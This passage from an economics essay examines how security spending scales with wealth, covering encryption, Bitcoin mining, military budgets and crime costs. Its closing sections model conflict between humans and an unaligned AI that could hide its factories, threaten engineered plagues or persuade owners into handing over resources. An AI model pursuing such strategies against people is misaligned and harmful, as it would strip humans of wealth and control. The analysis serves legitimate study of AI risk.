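Encryption scales better than any other defence here. A key of n bits (binary digits) has 2^n possible values, and an attacker with no better method has to try them one by one. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds very little to the owner's. Suppose a 100-bit key is just long enough to make a secret not worth attacking. If the secret becomes a thousand times more valuable, a 110-bit key is enough, because 2^10 is 1,024. If it becomes a million times more valuable, 120 bits are enough. The cost of security grows with the logarithm of wealth, so the share of wealth spent on it falls towards zero as wealth grows.

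This works only if the attacker has no shortcut. *Public-key cryptography*, which lets people who have never met communicate securely online, relies on mathematical problems that seem hard to solve, though nobody has proved that they are. An encryption method called the one-time pad is secure against any amount of computing. But it needs a random key as long as the message, delivered safely in advance, so its cost grows in proportion to the data it protects.

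In November 2026, Anthropic told cryptographers that its AI models had found a possible shortcut for future quantum computers attacking structured lattices. These mathematical objects underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to resist quantum attack. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new method would take vastly more computation against today's standards than earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the method doesn't break the standards.

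The result matters more for how security grows with key size. CIRG says that enlarging the standards in a certain way would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. The new attack runs in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows much more slowly than 2^n. For example, when n doubles from 256 to 512, 2^n is multiplied by a 78-digit number, while a simple quasi-polynomial formula, 2^((log₂ n)²), is multiplied by only about 131,000. The real attack has a different formula and enormous overheads, so these numbers illustrate only the difference in growth.

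Even the slower growth would leave defenders with a large advantage, since doubling the key length might raise the user's costs only two to four times. A more efficient attack could shrink that advantage. Suppose an attacker's work grew with the cube of the key length and the user's costs with its square. To resist an attacker with a thousand times the resources, the user would need a key ten times as long, at a hundred times the cost. If the user's wealth had also grown a thousandfold, the share spent on encryption would fall to a tenth of its earlier level, rather than to almost nothing.

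A separate and more urgent discovery became public on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic said that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards, but they have not published the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that a common type of encryption based on 256-bit elliptic curves is probably broken or much weaker than people thought. No official source has confirmed this.

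If the mathematics behind an encryption scheme fails, a longer key may not be enough, and owners may have to replace the scheme everywhere they use it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order had already moved the US government's deadline for adopting post-quantum encryption from 2035 to 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems to it in the first half of 2027, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The cost of replacing a scheme depends on how many systems an owner has and how easily it can update them. If a replacement took 1% of a year's resources and happened once every twenty years, it would use an average of 0.05% a year.

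Replacing the encryption can't protect a secret that an enemy has already copied in encrypted form. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. An owner that wants to keep a secret for centuries therefore faces a greater risk than one that only needs to prove today that an order is genuine.

Owners can reduce the risk by combining schemes based on different mathematics, as CIRG recommends. If each of two schemes had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. AI can also strengthen defence by showing which schemes resist attack. Anthropic found no better attack on *unstructured* lattices, which are less efficient, and some of its results strengthened the theoretical case for them. The discoveries of 2026 make encryption look less permanent, but it still seems cheap for owners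 who can replace it quickly.

### Paying guards when there are no police

Bitcoin uses cryptographic signatures to stop people from spending one another's coins, but it needs a much more expensive defence to stop them from spending their own coins twice. It has no bank to keep a trusted record, so computers called miners compete for a reward by adding each new block of payments to a shared record, the *blockchain*. They compete by making a huge number of guesses to find a winning number, a process known as *proof of work*. Anyone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent payments and spend the same coins again.

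Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, shows why this kind of security gets no cheaper with size. Miners keep joining until they spend about as much on computing as they earn, so a reward of p per block leads to about p of spending on security. An attacker has to match that spending for as long as the attack lasts. If the attack takes k blocks and is worth V, then, in simplified form, it is unprofitable only if

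k × p > V

The reward must meet this condition at all times, because an attack could come at any moment. If V rises a thousandfold, p must rise a thousandfold too.

Budish puts the average payment to miners in recent years at about $250,000 per block, or $36 million a day. If an attack took a full day, these payments would deter only attacks worth less than $36 million. To deter an attack worth $1 billion, the network would have to pay miners $1 billion a day, or $365 billion a year. Deterring an attack worth $1 trillion would cost $365 trillion a year, more than the world produces. The attacker might also collect the mining rewards during the attack, which under ideal conditions could reduce the attack's net cost to zero.

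Budish compares this to a bank with no protection except its own guards. A robber facing an ordinary bank also has to consider police reinforcements and the risk of prison, so the bank is safe if

cost of overcoming guards + cost of overcoming police + risk × punishment > V

Many banks can share one police force, and the threat of prison deters crimes without a trial. Bitcoin has only the first of these three costs, and its spending buys the same amount of protection whether a block contains large payments or small ones.

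The argument may hold even though Bitcoin has survived. Budish suggests that mining equipment has few other uses and could become worthless if a successful attack destroyed confidence in the currency. This could make an attack 1,000 to 10,000 times as expensive, but it would not stop a saboteur who wanted the currency to collapse. Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, is meant to imitate legal punishment by requiring participants to put down deposits that it can confiscate. Budish and two colleagues found that this could work without harming honest participants only if the network is reliable and the attacker holds less than two thirds of the deposits.

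Rival owners with no authority over them resemble the bank with no police, but they can still punish an attacker. Budish notes that an invaded country can call up reserves and strike back, so it doesn't need enough soldiers at the border to defeat every possible invasion. His result is most worrying for owners who can't tell who attacked them, as with many cyberattacks, or whose enemies have nothing to lose. Such owners would have to rely on guards alone, at a cost that grows in proportion to the value of what they protect.

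### Which wealth is cheap to protect

The table shows how much more defence an owner would need if an attacker's resources rose a thousandfold. It uses the examples above for encryption and missiles, starting from a 100-bit key and an attack by ten missiles.

| What the owner relies on | Extra defence needed |
|---|---|
| Encryption, if nobody finds a shortcut | A 110-bit key |
| Unchanging software with every flaw repaired | None |
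| Interceptors that each destroy their target 90% of the time | 4,000 times as many |
| Proof of work, if the prize also grows a thousandfold | 1,000 times the payments to miners |

Information therefore looks cheap to protect, especially for an owner who updates its software promptly and can change its encryption. Keeping copies in many places also makes the information hard to destroy. The owner may still need expensive defences for the computers that hold it, because encryption that stops a thief from reading files does not protect a data centre from a missile.

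Living things may be even harder to protect than computers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attack currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable AI model might not easily find a cure for a harmful biological agent designed with a weaker model. There is also no way to repair living bodies as quickly as developers can fix millions of computers with the same software update.

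How much these differences matter depends on what owners' wealth consists of. Suppose a tenth of an owner's wealth is information that costs 0.1% of its value to protect, and the rest is machines, energy and raw materials that cost 10% of their value to protect. Security then takes about 9% of the total, and free encryption would hardly change that. An AI-run economy would still need chips and power stations, so to keep their total security bill small, its owners would also need to make physical attacks expensive, for example by hiding what they own, spreading it out or staying far from rivals.

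## What societies have spent as they grew richer

Societies have chosen between arms and other goods throughout a long rise in wealth, so their past budgets offer a rough test of whether the share spent on security tends to grow, shrink or stay the same. Nobody has a long record of all security spending. Military budgets are the best substitute, though they leave out police, private guards, locks and most computer security.

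### From royal armies to the world wars

Early modern European governments spent most of their money on war. Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, list the share of state budgets spent on defence. England's share ranged from 62% to 89% in the years they list between 1690 and 1800, rising in wartime and falling in peace. Prussia's was at least 75% in every decade from 1711 to 1800. France's was above 90% in the 1640s and 1650s, but 25% in 1788.

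These are shares of government spending, and early modern governments were small compared with their economies. If a king took 10% of output in taxes and spent 80% of that on war, he spent 8% of output on war. Estimates of output for the period are rough, so actual shares could be well above or below this. Budget shares can also understate the cost of war. France's low figure for 1788 probably leaves out interest on debts from earlier wars, which by then took up much of the budget.

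Armies could become far more expensive without taking a larger share of the budget. French army spending averaged 99 million livres a year in the Dutch War of 1672–78 and 218 million in 1708–14. A weaker currency and a bigger army each explain part of the increase. Eloranta and Hoffman find that the burden on the budget was roughly the same in both periods.

The amount of tax rulers could collect also limited their spending. In the seventeenth century, western Europeans seem to have paid far more tax per head than people in China or the Ottoman Empire, and Eloranta and Hoffman think differences in income or in the frequency of war don't explain the gap. They suggest that rulers of very large states had trouble controlling their officials, while western European rulers raised more by bargaining with representative assemblies. A low military share in the past may therefore reflect a weak government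 rather than a safe population. A state that could direct an AI-run economy would not be limited by its ability to collect taxes.

The world wars show how much industrial countries can spend when they have to. Military spending reached as much as 40% of national output, according to Our World in Data's *Long-run trends in military spending and personnel* (2018). Another series from Our World in Data puts Britain's Second World War peak at around 53% of GDP, compared with about 2.5% in peacetime. At the peak of each war, about a tenth of the British population was in the armed forces.

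A poor country could not have done this, because its people would have starved. Comparing rich and poor countries' military spending as a share of GDP is therefore misleading. The Global Military Spending Dataset (Barnum and colleagues, 2025), published by Our World in Data, covers 1816 to 2019 and also compares military spending with surplus income, which is what people have left after meeting their basic needs. Suppose people need $800 a year to survive. A country with an income of $1,000 a head that spends $30 a head on its army uses 3% of its income but 15% of its surplus. A country with an income of $50,000 a head that also spends 3% uses 3.05% of its surplus. The same share of GDP is a much lighter burden for the rich country, which could also raise that share much further in an emergency.

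### A falling share and a rising total

The world spent about 6% of its output on defence in 1960, according to Our World in Data. SIPRI puts the share at 2.2% in 2016 and 2.5% in 2025. The two series may not match exactly, and nobody knows precisely how large the Soviet economy or military budget was, but the share is clearly much lower now than in 1960.

World military spending has risen to about 3.3 times its 1960 level, because output grew roughly eightfold while the share spent on the military fell from 6% to 2.5%. That corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6 with respect to output. Population growth accounts for most of the increase, but spending per person has not clearly fallen. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) puts it at $352 in 2025, the highest since 1990.

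If the elasticity stayed at 0.6 while the world became a thousand times richer, the military share would fall from 2.5% to about 0.16%, which would support people who expect security to become a minor expense. But this result depends heavily on the choice of dates, because 1960 was a tense year in the Cold War and the share fell sharply when that rivalry ended. Between 2016 and 2025, military spending rose by 41% after inflation, faster than output, which implies an elasticity of roughly 1.5. China's military spending grew by 62% over the same period and stayed at an estimated 1.7% of GDP, so its elasticity was about 1.

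The average country's armed forces shrank from 638 members per 100,000 people in the 2008 edition of the Global Peace Index to 518 in the 2026 edition. Military spending still rose over those years because armies bought more equipment. As machines replace soldiers, the number of people in uniform will become a less and less reliable measure of what security costs.

### Rearmament since 2022

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, up 2.9% from 2024 after inflation, SIPRI reported in April 2026. It was the eleventh annual rise in a row. Spending fell by 7.5% in the United States, which approved no new money that year for military aid to Ukraine through its defence department. It rose by 9.2% in the rest of the world, and by 14% in Europe.

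SIPRI tries to include everything a country spends on its armed forces, from salaries and pensions to weapons research and military aid. It leaves out civil defence, veterans' benefits and ordinary policing. Some governments also hide a lot of their military spending. About 79% of Russia's national defence budget was classified in 2025, and Iran pays for parts of its drone and missile programmes outside its official budget, often with oil revenue.

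In June 2025, NATO members agreed to raise their target for military spending from 2% of GDP to 5% by 2035. At least 3.5% of GDP must go on core military spending, and the other 1.5% can go on related purposes, such as protecting infrastructure or preparing civilians for emergencies. SIPRI warns that the second category is so loosely defined that governments may relabel civilian projects to meet the target. Italy reportedly tried to include the cost of a bridge to Sicily. By SIPRI's count, Poland (4.5%) and Latvia (3.6%) were the only members to spend more than 3.5% of GDP on their militaries in 2025.

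NATO's members produce about half of the world's output and spend an average of about 2.7% of their own output on their militaries. If they all raised this to 3.5% and nothing else changed, world military spending would rise from 2.5% of world output to about 2.9%. Even if they spent the full 5% on their armed forces, it would rise only to about 3.7%, still well below the 1960 level.

Other governments also plan to spend more on defence. The European Commission's ReArm Europe Plan aims to mobilise up to €800 billion, and Taiwan's government has pledged to reach 5% of GDP by 2030. The American defence figure for the 2027 fiscal year is $1.5 trillion, close to 40% more than in 2026 after inflation, according to a Center for Strategic & International Studies estimate cited by Econlife (2026). Econlife reports that defence is projected to take 3.7% of GDP, up from about 3% in recent years. Spending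 the full $1.5 trillion in one year would take a larger share, so perhaps the government will spend some of it in later years.

War also causes losses that military budgets don't include. The Institute for Economics & Peace estimates that the 2026 war with Iran will cost the world about 0.6% of GDP in its first year, mostly through its effects on trade and on fragile economies. That is about a quarter of what the world spends on its armed forces.

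### Income, threats and habit

A country may spend more on arms because it has grown richer or because it faces greater threats, and wealth and threats often change together. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) tried to measure the effect of threats separately in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, using data on 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. An earlier version, *The Effects of the Security Environment on Military Expenditures*, describes the method.

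They first estimated the chance that each pair of countries would have a deadly military dispute, using factors that theories of international relations treat as important. They then combined the estimates for all of a country's possible opponents. For example, if a country has a 5% chance of a deadly dispute with each of two neighbours in a given year, and the two risks are independent, its chance of at least one such dispute that year is 9.75%. Finally, they compared this combined risk with the country's military spending, allowing for other influences such as arms races and military spending by friendly countries.

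Nordhaus and colleagues found that a rise of one percentage point in the predicted risk of a deadly dispute increases military spending by about 3%. At that rate, a country whose risk rose from 2% to 12% would spend about a third more. Counting actual wars instead of predicted risk could be misleading, since a well-armed country may have few wars because its arms deter attack, and it would then appear to spend heavily for no reason.

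*Forecasting military expenditure* (Böhmelt and Bove, 2014) tested how well the same model could predict future budgets. The best predictors were a country's past spending and its political and economic characteristics. Threats from abroad also improved the forecasts, but less than the earlier work might suggest. Both results can be true. South Korea, for example, has faced the same enemy for more than seventy years, so its previous budget already reflects that threat, and knowing about North Korea adds little to a forecast of next year's.

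Recent figures suggest that threats can affect the share of GDP a country spends on its military much more than income does. In 2025 Switzerland spent 0.8%, Japan 1.4%, the United States 3.1% and Israel 7.8%, although all four are rich. Germany's share rose from 1.1% in 2016 to 2.3% in 2025, and Poland's from 1.9% to 4.5%. Neither country's income changed nearly enough to explain the increase. Ukraine's share was 3.7% in 2016, two years after Russia first invaded, and rose about tenfold as the war expanded.

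If threats determine the share, growth alone won't reduce it for a country whose enemies grow at the same pace. None of these studies covers a case in which several rivals each became a hundred times richer within a few decades, so their estimates are a weak guide to a world transformed by AI. They also provide little evidence on whether rich people value safety more, since a fall in danger could easily hide a rising demand for safety.

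### Guards, police and the cost of violence

Military budgets leave out most of what people spend to protect themselves from other people in their own country. The Institute for Economics & Peace, which gives the broadest recent estimate, puts the economic impact of violence in 2025 at $21.8 trillion, or 10.5% of world GDP. The figure is in *purchasing power parity* dollars, which adjust for differences in prices between countries.

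The total is much larger than what people spend on security. It includes the cost of suicide and about $3.1 trillion of indirect losses, such as the lost earnings of murder victims and refugees. A further $9.3 trillion is a "multiplier", an estimate of the extra benefits of moving money from things like prisons to more productive uses. The multiplier equals the direct costs, so military spending of $4.7 trillion appears in the total as nearly $9.5 trillion.

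The world spends about $8.7 trillion, or 4.2% of its GDP, directly on armed forces, internal security (police, courts and prisons) and private security. This is probably the best single figure for current security spending, though it leaves out locks, alarms, most cybersecurity and legal work that only offsets the work of opposing lawyers. It also includes some court work that would be useful even if nobody stole or fought.

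By the same rough estimates, military spending rose by 66% after inflation between 2008 and 2025, internal security spending rose by 55%, and private security spending barely changed. World output grew by roughly 70%, so their combined share of output fell slightly. Comparing totals from different editions of the index would be misleading. Vision of Humanity's *What is the economic impact of violence in 2025*, which presents the previous edition, puts the 2024 total at $19.97 trillion, or 11.6% of GDP, while the new edition puts it at about $21.1 trillion. A change in data or methods must account for much of the difference.

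Labour is another measure of security costs. John Stuart Mill complained in 1848 that a great proportion of the world's efforts and talents were "employed in merely neutralizing one another". In *Guard Labor*, Bowles and Jayadev (2004) tried to count the people in the United States whom this might describe. They included soldiers, weapons makers, police, private guards, prison staff and prisoners. They also included supervisors and the unemployed, on the theory that employers use supervision and the fear of losing a job to make people work harder.

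Jayadev and Bowles found that about one in five American employees did guard labour, not counting prisoners and the unemployed. The military part fell from 5.4% of the labour force in 1966 to 1.5% in 2002, but guards and prisoners increased in the decades after the Second World War. The share of guards working for private employers rose from 28% in 1890 to 47% in 2002. Guard labour of all kinds, including the unemployed, ranged from about a tenth of the labour force in Switzerland to over a fifth in Britain and the United States. It was higher in more unequal countries, almost entirely because they had more supervisors.

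Most of the total therefore depends on whether supervision counts as a security cost. Bowles and Jayadev accept that many supervisors also solve technical problems or coordinate work. A critic writing for Econlib, an economics website, objects that supervisors are the largest group in a category whose name suggests police and soldiers. The critic also notes that the economic historian Douglass North saw such workers as adding value. The number is far smaller without supervisors. The economist Martin Hart-Landsberg counted 5.2 million Americans working in protective services, the military or weapons production in 2011, about 3.4% of the labour force.

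Supervision might still matter in an economy run by AI. An owner unsure of its AI systems' loyalty would have to pay for other systems to watch them, which would be a security cost even without an outside threat. If the owner could trust its systems completely, this part of guard labour would disappear.

### The cost of crime and of computer security

Estimates of the cost of crime vary even more. In *The Aggregate Burden of Crime*, Anderson (1999) tried to count every direct and indirect cost of crime in the United States, including the time criminals could have spent on honest work. The total was more than $1.7 trillion a year, of which $603 billion was property criminals took from victims, according to the trade magazine Security Sales & Integration. Since theft moves wealth without destroying it, the loss to society was about $1.1 trillion, or $4,118 per American.

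*The Aggregate Cost of Crime in the United States* (Anderson, 2021) estimates the yearly cost at $4.71 trillion to $5.76 trillion, or $2.86 trillion to $3.92 trillion without transfers to criminals. The lower range is very roughly 12% to 18% of American GDP at the time. The 1999 figure was about 12%, but the later estimate covers more kinds of cost, so we can't conclude that the burden of crime has grown.

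Much of the cost of crime isn't spending. *Incidence and Costs of Personal and Property Crimes in the USA, 2017* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) estimated a total of $2.6 trillion, of which $620 billion was monetary. The rest was the estimated value of victims' pain, fear and lost quality of life. The US Government Accountability Office found that researchers' estimates of the total ranged from $690 billion to $3.41 trillion a year. American governments spend about $330 billion a year on police, courts and prisons, or roughly 1.4% of GDP.

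Anderson's estimates include the time people lose to avoiding crime, which rarely appears in any budget. An adult who spent two minutes a day locking doors, finding keys and entering passwords would lose about 12 hours a year, equivalent to about 0.7% of an 1,800-hour working year. AI systems would probably do such things far faster, but they might also have to check every message and instruction they received.

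Cybersecurity spending is small but growing quickly. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) put worldwide spending on information security at $193 billion in 2024 and $213 billion in 2025. Software Strategies Blog reports that in September 2026 Gartner forecast $247.5 billion for 2026, 13.6% more than the year before, and $372.8 billion for 2030. The 2026 total is about 0.2% of world output. It covers what customers pay for security products and services, so it probably excludes most of the salaries of companies' own security staff.

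If cybersecurity spending kept growing at the 10.8% a year that Gartner expects up to 2030, and world output grew by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, cybersecurity's share of output would double about every 13 years but still be below 1% in 2050. The share has risen so far partly because more of the economy now runs on computers, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that each computer has become more expensive to protect.

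The estimates in the table overlap, so adding them together would count some spending more than once. A guard at an army base could appear in four of them, and an antivirus program that a defence ministry buys could appear in three.

| Source | Estimate | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | $2.9 trillion, or 2.5% of world GDP | Armed forces, military research and military aid |
| Institute for Economics & Peace, full estimate | $21.8 trillion, or 10.5% of world GDP | Security spending, losses from violence and suicide, and a multiplier |
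| Institute for Economics & Peace, direct security spending only | $8.7 trillion, or about 4.2% of world GDP | Armed forces, police, courts, prisons and private security |
| Bowles and Jayadev | About 20% of US employees | Soldiers, weapons makers, police, guards and, above all, supervisors |
| Hart-Landsberg | 5.2 million US workers, or about 3.4% of the labour force | Soldiers, weapons makers, police and guards |
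| Anderson (2021) | $2.9 trillion to $3.9 trillion a year in the United States | Policing, private precautions, victims' losses, fear and lost time |
| Gartner | $247.5 billion, or about 0.2% of world GDP | Purchases of computer security products and services |

### Why the military share fell after 1945

Four explanations for the fall are nuclear deterrence, alliances, trade, and a shift in wealth towards people's skills, which are hard to seize. They have very different implications for a world with advanced AI. The end of the Cold War also mattered a great deal, but it doesn't explain why no equally expensive rivalry followed for so long.

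Nuclear weapons can make a large army seem unnecessary, because no conquest is worth the loss of one's own cities. They couldn't protect distant allies or win small wars, though, so the superpowers kept buying tanks, ships and aircraft as well. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the world was still spending about 6% of output on defence in 1960. Deterrence may have prevented a third world war, which would have been far more expensive than any peacetime army, but it doesn't explain the whole fall in peacetime spending, especially in countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally.

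Deterrence would still work in a machine economy if owners had something valuable that they couldn't hide. A few enormous data centres are at least as easy to hit as a city. An AI that could store copies of itself in thousands of secret places would be harder to deter, and so would an owner whose sensors could find all of an enemy's missiles before launch.

Alliances probably explain much of the low spending in western Europe. Members of NATO could rely on the United States, which spent more than any other country. SIPRI attributes Europe's rearmament since 2022 partly to doubts about whether America would still defend its allies, which supports this explanation. A protector's spending counts towards the world total, so alliances lower the world's share only if one strong force replaces several weaker ones or leads enemies to arm less.

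In an AI-run world, alliances could save just as much if the members still needed one another. But if one country's automated industry grew until it produced more than all its allies combined, their help would add little to its strength, and it would have less reason to risk a war for them. The allies would then have to arm themselves, as Europeans are doing now, or give in to whoever threatened them.

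Trade rose from under 40% of world GDP at the end of the Cold War to over 60% by the mid-2000s, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. Countries that trade heavily have more to lose from war, and the military share was falling during much of this period. Trade then stopped growing relative to GDP, and governments imposed about 3,000 trade restrictions in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2019. The timing fits the idea that trade reduces military spending, but peace also makes trade easier, so it is hard to tell which caused the other.

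Automation could weaken this restraint. Countries trade partly because their workers and firms are good at different things. If every country could run the same AI systems and build the same robots, each could make most goods at home, and they would trade mainly raw materials. For now AI has the opposite effect, because the most advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries. A war that cut off these suppliers would hurt almost everyone who wanted more computing power, including the country that started it.

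### Whether wealth can be seized

The last explanation matters most for AI. In a modern economy, most income goes to people for their work, and much of the value of that work lies in what they know. An invader that captures a city of engineers can't carry off their skills and may have trouble making them work well. Many will leave, go on strike or do as little as possible. Buying what they make is usually cheaper. Medieval wealth, by contrast, was mostly land, which a conqueror could take over along with the peasants who farmed it.

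Some people argue that AI will reverse this change. If machines can do nearly all work, wages will become a small part of income, and the rest will go to whoever owns the machines, land and minerals. A conqueror could take those without the cooperation of the people who lived there. The conqueror could replace the local AI systems with copies of its own and run the captured factories almost as well as the previous owner. War would then let a country take nearly everything that trade now provides.

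In the constant-share model with decisiveness at 1, two equal rivals would spend today's 2.5% of output on arms if about 5% of their output were open to seizure. If AI raised the exposed share to 50%, two equal rivals would spend 25% and ten would spend 45%. The fall in the military share since 1945 would then be a poor guide to the future, because it happened while wealth was becoming harder to steal.

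Oil gives some support to this argument, since an invader can pump it with a small workforce. Of the ten countries that SIPRI lists as spending the largest shares of GDP on their militaries in 2025, six are large exporters of oil or gas: Algeria, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan, Oman and Kuwait. Iraq seized Kuwait's oil fields in 1990. But oil revenue also lets a government buy weapons without taxing its people, and most of these countries are in dangerous regions. Norway, which is also rich in oil, spent only 1.6% of GDP on its military in 2016, when it had a strong alliance and felt fairly safe. This suggests that allies can keep security spending low even where much of a country's wealth is easy to seize.

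Skills may also have protected wealth less than the argument assumes. Nazi Germany extracted much of the output of occupied France, an industrial country with an educated workforce, by forcing the French government to make payments. Most people kept working because they had families to feed. If skilled economies were already worth conquering in the 1940s, the shift towards skilled work can't be the main reason conquest has become rare.

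Machines may be harder to steal than they look. Owners could design chips that run only if given a new secret code every day, or keep the software encrypted and delete the keys if an enemy came near. Robots could wreck their own factories before an invader arrived. If owners could make nine tenths of what an invader captured useless, the exposed share of output in the earlier example would fall from half to 5%, and two rivals would go back to spending 2.5% on arms. Captured computers also lose value much faster than land or people, since one of today's best chips may be hardly worth its electricity in ten years.

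These defences have weaknesses. An attacker who stole the codes in advance could capture the machines intact. An enemy could also trigger any system that lets an owner shut down all its machines at once. And an owner facing defeat might prefer to hand over most of its factories to keep a few, especially if the attacker threatened to destroy everything otherwise.

A growing owner might also find it easier to build new machines than to steal them. If its automated industry doubles every year, it could spend a year fighting for a rival's factories and perhaps lose, or spend that year building as many factories as the rival has. Building would usually be the better choice while unused land, energy and minerals remain. Once all of these have owners, growing much further requires taking what others hold.

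Raw materials and energy are also the hardest forms of wealth to make useless to a thief. A company can lock its chips, but nobody can lock an ore deposit, a river or starlight. Raw materials and energy make up a small part of the world's wealth today, because most of the value of a phone or a bridge comes from the skill and effort of making it. If AI made that skill and effort very cheap, most of the remaining value could be in the matter and energy themselves, which an invader could use as easily as their owner.

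## Whether the costs fall equally on humans and their rivals

If AI makes wealth easier to steal, security may take a larger share of some owners' wealth than of others'. That would change how the remaining wealth is divided, as well as reducing the total. Suppose humans and an unaligned AI each hold 50 units of wealth. If both spend a fifth of it on security, each has 40 left and still owns half of the total. If humans have to spend 30% and the AI only 10%, humans have 35 left and the AI has 45. The total is still 80, but humans own only 44% of it.

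### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer found that the poorer side often gains on the richer one, even though the richer side can buy more weapons. He called this the *paradox of power*. In the basic model, arms determine how everything the two sides produce is divided. When decisiveness is 1, sides with 60 and 40 units each spend 25 on arms. They produce 35 and 15 units of goods and split the total equally, so each ends up with 25. The richer side has lost 58% of what it started with and the poorer side 38%.

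The two sides spend the same amount because they are fighting over the same pool. One more gun improves either side's odds by the same amount and takes the same amount of goods out of the pool, so both stop at the same number of guns. Those guns take up a much larger fraction of the poorer side's resources.

With 99 units against 1, the small side can't match its rival, so it puts everything it has into arms. The large side does best by spending 9 units on arms. It then produces 90 units of goods and keeps nine tenths of them, or 81. The small side gets the other 9, nine times what it started with.

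| Small side's resources, out of 100 | Arms spending by both sides | Large side ends with | Small side ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 32 | 47 | 22 |
| 1 | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 98 | 0.99 |

Wittenberg (2008), in *To Prey or Not to Prey?*, shows that total waste stays the same at any moderate level of inequality between the sides and falls only when one side becomes marginal. A tiny rival therefore causes little waste but can multiply its own wealth many times over.

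In this contest, it would be disastrous for humans to copy the AI, which Christiano suggests as a way to keep their 99%. If ninety-nine human groups each put everything into arms, as the AI does, nobody would produce anything.

Hirshleifer's examples of the paradox of power, which Caruso quotes, include the Vietnam War and the poor nomads who preyed on richer cities and empires. Laboratory experiments also support the paradox, though Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008), in *The Paradox of Power*, add that the richer side gains on the poorer one if conflict is decisive enough. If one side starts with 99 units and the other with 1, the model implies that the richer side gains when decisiveness is above about 3.7. At a decisiveness of 2, the poorer side still ends with almost 3 units.

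Weapon quality also affects the outcome. If each of the AI's weapons were worth ten of the humans', the AI could turn its 1 unit into 23. If each human weapon were worth nine of the AI's, perhaps because humans were defending prepared positions, the AI would end with about 3 units.

An AI that is good at producing things might do worse than one that isn't. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that the more productive side arms less, because it gives up more goods for each unit of resources it puts into weapons. If humans and an AI had equal resources but the AI were four times as productive, humans would buy twice as many arms and win two thirds of the output. This assumes that the AI is no better than humans at making weapons, which seems unlikely.

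The paradox of power may not hold between humans and AI. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that if the two sides dislike risk, or if their labour or goods are worth more in combination, they stop arming equally and the richer side is more likely to win. Cruz and Torrens (2019), in *The paradox of power revisited*, model groups that fight one another while their members also fight among themselves. They find that the paradox holds within groups but not between them, and a struggle between humans and AI systems might be mainly between groups.

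### How secure holdings change the result

These results assume that all output can be seized. If only a tenth of output were exposed, the side with 99 units would spend about 2 on arms instead of 9 and end with 94, while the small side would end with 3. If only a hundredth were exposed, each side would spend a quarter of a unit on arms, and the small side would end with about 1.2. Secure property therefore reduces waste and also protects the large side's share.

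One side's property might be much more secure than the other's. If humans and an AI started with 50 units each and equally good weapons, but the AI had hidden its factories so well that only the humans' output was exposed, then with decisiveness at 1, humans would spend about 14 on arms and the AI about 9. Humans would end with 22 and the AI with 55, leaving humans with less than a third of the remaining wealth.

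### Bodies and minds as targets

Several of the eleven items on Christiano's list concern differences between humans and their rivals. He considers the difficulty of aligning AI the most important, because humans can't copy a strategy that depends on capable AI if their own AI systems won't work for them. The other items would matter even if humans solved that problem.

One reason security might cost humans more than their AI rivals is that humans need to stay alive. An AI whose only goal is making paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on, and it has no body to protect. Humans also need to survive long enough to work out what they want and tell their AI systems. Christiano notes that machines could instead be more vulnerable, since they depend on complicated infrastructure that an enemy could attack.

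Great wealth would make it easier to protect human bodies. If a shelter that could keep out any disease cost $1 million per person, sheltering eight billion people would take about 70 years of today's world output, but only about 7% of one year's output in a world a thousand times richer. Defence budgets would leave out what might be the larger loss, because people who could never safely go outdoors would lose much of what they wanted their wealth for.

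Persuasion could be a harder problem. If an AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect it by changing the owner's mind, without attacking the AI or killing anyone. People could protect themselves by talking to others only in carefully controlled settings. Christiano thinks they would lose more this way than through physical isolation, because they care so much about contact with other people.

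Humans may lose their wealth without being manipulated. In a comment on his own essay, Christiano writes that he is particularly worried about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and he thinks this probably belongs on the list too. Owning 99 per cent of the world's wealth would give humans little protection against this.

Wei Dai adds that people may fail to understand a rival's strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that respected its owner's mistaken wishes would then fall behind one that just pursued its goal. Christiano replies that owners don't need to understand the details. They can tell an AI to gather resources and keep its owners in control, and let it decide whether that means starting a car company. This would probably work for investments, but less well if the winning strategy required something the owner wouldn't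 approve without understanding it.

### Spending now while a rival saves

Humans also want to enjoy some of their wealth now. If an AI with 1 unit saves all of it for the long run, while humans with 99 save only a tenth, the AI has 1 unit saved against their 9.9. Its share of long-run influence rises from 1% to about 9%, which Christiano gives as roughly 10%. Humans enjoy the other 89 units, so spending them isn't a security cost, but it can make security harder to pay for. An AI that cares only about the future may also be more willing to give up present comforts to defend itself.

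Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that otherwise leaves humans able to copy the AI's strategies. Dai objects that even a one-time advantage could lose humans much of the universe's potential value, particularly if they would care more about the distant future after careful thought. Christiano agrees that people's failure to understand or care about the long run is a worry.

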